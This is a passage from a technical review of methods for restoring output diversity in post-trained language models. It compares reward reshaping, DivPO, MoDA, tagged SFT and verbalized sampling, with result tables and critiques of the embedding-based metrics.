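3. From these it chooses an anchor z that has a high probability under the reference model.
4. It raises the reward of each rarer good answer y to r(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].
5. Training continues as usual with the new rewards.

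Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another. The ordinary RLVR optimum preserves this ratio. At β = 0.1, the rarer solution's reward rises by 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27. In the new optimum, this multiplies its odds relative to the other solution by 15, so the two become equally likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that proposes molecules. They report more variety with no loss of quality. The method worked with either direction of the KL divergence, and both directions failed without it. This supports their explanation fairly directly, because the method changes only the target distribution, not the training algorithm.

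The method aims to give every good text the same probability, so an idea that can be worded in more ways gets more probability in total. If one proof has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first gets 99% of their combined probability. The method also can't raise the reward of an answer the model never writes during training.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Preference data can encourage variety without changing the loss function. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, a way of choosing the pairs for DPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward threshold separates the good ones from the bad. DivPO then picks the good answer that differs most from the other good ones as the winner, and the bad answer that differs least from the other bad ones as the loser.

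DivPO tests whether models tuned with DPO vary less because of the algorithm or because of the preferences they learn. In ordinary preference data, the winner is often the more conventional answer, because raters tend to favour familiar text. DivPO instead picks as the winner the least conventional answer that is still good enough.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares a newer method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), against DivPO as a baseline. During training, the model receives each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction of the form "You are role 3". Each answer receives one reward for quality and another for its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. Users who want one reliable answer leave the role out.

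An answer can differ just because it is bad, so it earns the second reward only if its quality is above a threshold. Before training, a reward model scores five of the original model's answers to the prompt. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest and average scores. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role. When MoDA was trained for variety without the quality reward, its answers were the most varied of any version but the least accurate.

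The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer directly or reason first. The first two columns show averages across four sets of open-ended tasks in creative writing and scientific ideas. The third shows answer quality on one of those sets, NoveltyBench, and the last shows average accuracy on seven standard tests.

| Version | Embedding distance | Effective answers (Vendi) | NoveltyBench quality | Test accuracy |
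|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original | 0.164 | 2.0 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| Direct, DivPO | 0.271 | 2.8 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| Direct, MoDA | 0.419 | 3.9 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Reasoning, original | 0.174 | 2.1 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| Reasoning, DivPO | 0.218 | 2.4 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| Reasoning, MoDA | 0.695 | 6.7 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

With direct answers, MoDA's gains were uneven across tasks. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the MoDA version gave 40. When the models were asked for a plausible future research paper, embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 with MoDA, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

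Two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for more than 80% of the rise in test accuracy, and the average gain on the other five is 2.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected format, since a Llama model in the same experiments scored 16% on MMLU before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The accuracy tests also use the model without roles, so they don't measure the quality of its varied answers.

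The native quality scores are a better guide for that. With reasoning switched on, NoveltyBench quality fell by almost a third. On one set of general requests, the average distance between answers to the same prompt reached 0.909. In *Artificial Hivemind*, answers to entirely different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, or a distance of 0.8 to 0.9. The comparison is rough because embedding models differ, but answers this far apart may no longer address the same request.

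The diversity measures also favour MoDA, because it was trained with a reward for distance between embeddings and all three measures rely on embeddings. Variety in direct answers rose by 155% when measured by embedding distance, but by only 13% when measured by a classifier that uses embeddings to estimate whether one answer implies another.

DivPO's results need similar care, since they come from researchers promoting a different method. They gave the trained models numbered roles during the diversity tests, and roles add some variety without training. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's when prompted with roles. If this figure refers to the same four task sets, roles alone would bring the distance to about 0.24 and the effective number of answers to about 2.75, close to DivPO's scores. DivPO may therefore have added little variety beyond what the roles provided.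 Still, DPO usually reduces variety and DivPO did not, which suggests that the choice of preferred answers matters a great deal.

### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

These methods leave SFT alone, although it accounts for a large share of the lost variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to let SFT improve a model's wording without narrowing what it writes about. They treat choosing a subject and putting it into words as separate steps, because SFT otherwise also limits the choice of subject to whatever the example answers happen to cover.

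Their method starts before SFT, when another model labels each passage of the base model's training text with short tags for features such as topic, setting, characters and events. The base model learns to write these tags before each passage, and so learns to state a wide range of subjects explicitly. During SFT, tags also precede each example answer but are excluded from the loss, so the model learns to turn tags into good answers without learning to prefer the examples' subjects. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, and then writes a story to fit them.

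The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the variety of stories beginning "Once upon a time". They had a larger model label each story's main character, location, genre and five other features, then averaged the entropy of the labels.

| Version | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
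| Tags in both stages | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Tags in both stages, but none written before the story | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest tagged model closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model, and the other two sizes closed 73% and 56%. At every size, average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT, and mathematics scores were also close. The method needed both tagged base training and tags before each story. When Springer and colleagues introduced tags only at the SFT stage, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so developers can't apply the method to an existing base model.

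Springer and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning the largest model on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics equally. With ordinary SFT, the output had more varied topics when the training set did. With tags, topic variety depended much less on the training set, and the variety of character types hardly depended on it at all. This is good evidence that SFT on a narrow set of examples can narrow a model's output, and that developers can prevent much of this while still using SFT.

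Skobelev and colleagues rely on the same transfer but make the examples more varied. Their fine-tuning on survey answers, described earlier, brought the variety of four models within 10% of the human level after training on about 3,000 answers. Springer and colleagues, however, found that more SFT examples made stories less varied. The two findings are compatible because in both cases the model's variety moves towards that of its examples, and an ordinary SFT dataset may show only one kind of good answer to a request.

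Fine-tuning towards a target also needs enough data. In a test with artificial languages, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. Even among models that began with a nearly flat distribution, most became too concentrated as they trained, because each learned chance features of its own sample. Fine-tuning on a few hundred human answers may therefore reduce variety further.

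In their programming experiment, the models' programs reached the human level of variety, but the experiment doesn't show how this affected quality. The human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python to count, so some of the variety may come from programs that don't work and are of little use.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

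Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several responses with a numerical probability for each. In the standard version, they ask for five responses, each in its own labelled section, and tell the model to sample at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they ask for responses that each have a probability below 0.10, to bring out less obvious ones.

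Verbalized sampling increased variety in poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by embedding distance, compared with asking for one answer at a time. The test used 30 answers per prompt and models from several companies. For a story that had to start with the words "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three versions in which a woman named Elara disappears and leaves Liam behind. Verbalized sampling produced a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

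Human judges saw a smaller difference. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. For stories, the plain list barely helped, and most of the gain came from adding the request for probabilities. A list helps because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. It is less clear why asking for probabilities should improve a story. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

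The gain in variety was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for the smaller models in the same families. The standard prompt lowered quality somewhat, more so in the smaller models. Two variants of the prompt, one that has the model reason first and one that continues over several turns, avoided this loss and improved quality in the larger models. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality.

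Verbalized sampling also worked on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 40 such questions, in lists of 20. The lists covered more of the possible answers than ordinary prompting did, and nearly all were still correct. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the simulated donors gave amounts closer to those in real conversations, though they still used more complicated language than real donors.

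Zhang and colleagues generated poems with the model from each training stage of Tülu 3, which is built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, under a quarter of the original. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% across the stages, so the model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity even after DPO. This suggests that DPO made many poems unlikely answers to an ordinary prompt without removing the model's ability to write them. The result doesn't prove that raters' preference for typical text caused the loss, because it fits any explanation in which the model can still write the alternatives.

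### Changing the question from one call to the next

A list doesn't help when each simulated person has to give one answer and then act on it, so for this case Jang and colleagues vary the prompt between calls. Each prompt randomly combines one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three placements of the persona, which gives 36 possible combinations. The number of calls stays the same.

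On their 100 opinion questions, this lowered GPT-4o's mean total variation distance from the real answers by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes that kept the wording the same, such as different spacing and punctuation, had only 13% of this effect on a smaller set of questions.

When a model nearly always gives the same answer, almost any added randomness will bring it closer to a real population, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new variety followed real differences between people. Democratic and Republican personas differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27, and the direction of the difference matched the real surveys on 76% of questions, up from 64%. Noise alone would have made the two groups harder to tell apart. It is still unknown why reordering the options changes an otherwise fixed answer.

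When a description is enough, asking the model for a direct estimate is still a better choice than this method. GPT-4o's direct estimates of public opinion were even closer, at 0.22, and needed only one call per question.

### Asking for something different

D K and Hatzel tried a more obvious instruction on the story prompts from their main experiment. They told each model to write a story as different as possible from those its group had already written. The models in a group took turns, and each one saw all the earlier stories, including its own.

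Each model's stories became less similar to each other, but they usually remained closer to each other than to other models' stories, and all the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. GPT-5.2's stories were especially likely to be judged the closest match, regardless of the reference. The study used its small preference model to judge similarity. This is less reliable than the method in its main experiment, but the gap between models and human writers was too large for the lower reliability to matter much.

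This result need not contradict the good results of verbalized sampling on stories, because the two studies set different standards. Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with ordinary prompting of the same model, while D K and Hatzel compared models with people. A method can double a low score and still leave it far below the human level. The instruction may also be weak because it specifies what a model should avoid but not what to write instead. Several models could all depart from the earlier stories in the same way.

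### Whether prompting can undo the effects of training

One prompt recovers two thirds of a base model's variety, which is hard to reconcile with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the only change they made at inference was to suppress the reasoning text of the Olmo 3 Think models. They did not ask for several answers at once, request probabilities or vary the wording of the prompt.

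Their result concerns the distribution of answers to one fixed prompt. That distribution depends on the model's weights, and changing the output format did not widen it. Verbalized sampling leaves the distribution unchanged but uses a different prompt, which the model answers with more variety. This is consistent with the gap Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o between drawing single answers and describing a distribution.

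Even with verbalized sampling, poems from the model after DPO were a third less varied than the base model's, although some of that difference may have come from base model text that wasn't a usable poem. Springer and colleagues tested two other prompting strategies on Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. One had the model brainstorm ideas before writing, and the other asked for several different stories at once. Both produced more varied stories than a direct request did, but neither made a tuned model's stories as varied as its base model's.

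Karouzos and colleagues also doubt that better data would be enough. Because two training lines with different data ended with similar diversity, they expect more varied examples to slow the decline without changing where it ends, and they think the training algorithm must change. The results from Springer and colleagues' tagged models are partly evidence against this view, because SFT on the same examples left very different amounts of variety depending on how the models had been prepared. But the tagged models never went through preference tuning, which might have removed the variety that the tags had preserved.

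### Small models and automatic scores

Researchers have tested most of the training methods only on small models. They used 7 billion parameters for soft preference learning, at most 9 billion for MoDA, at most 4 billion for fine-tuning on survey answers and 2.5 billion for tagged training. Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger tuned models usually wrote less varied ones, so a method has a smaller gap to close in a small model than in a large one. Researchers have tested prompting methods on large models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

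The variety scores also differ in what they measure. Much of the evidence for soft preference learning and MoDA comes from embedding distance, which also rises when answers become scrambled or irrelevant. Springer and colleagues looked at concrete features such as setting and genre, but had another model label them. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge variety, but on only ten topics per task. None of these tests examined emotional arcs, which became more uniform in one workshop study even after training meant to preserve diversity.
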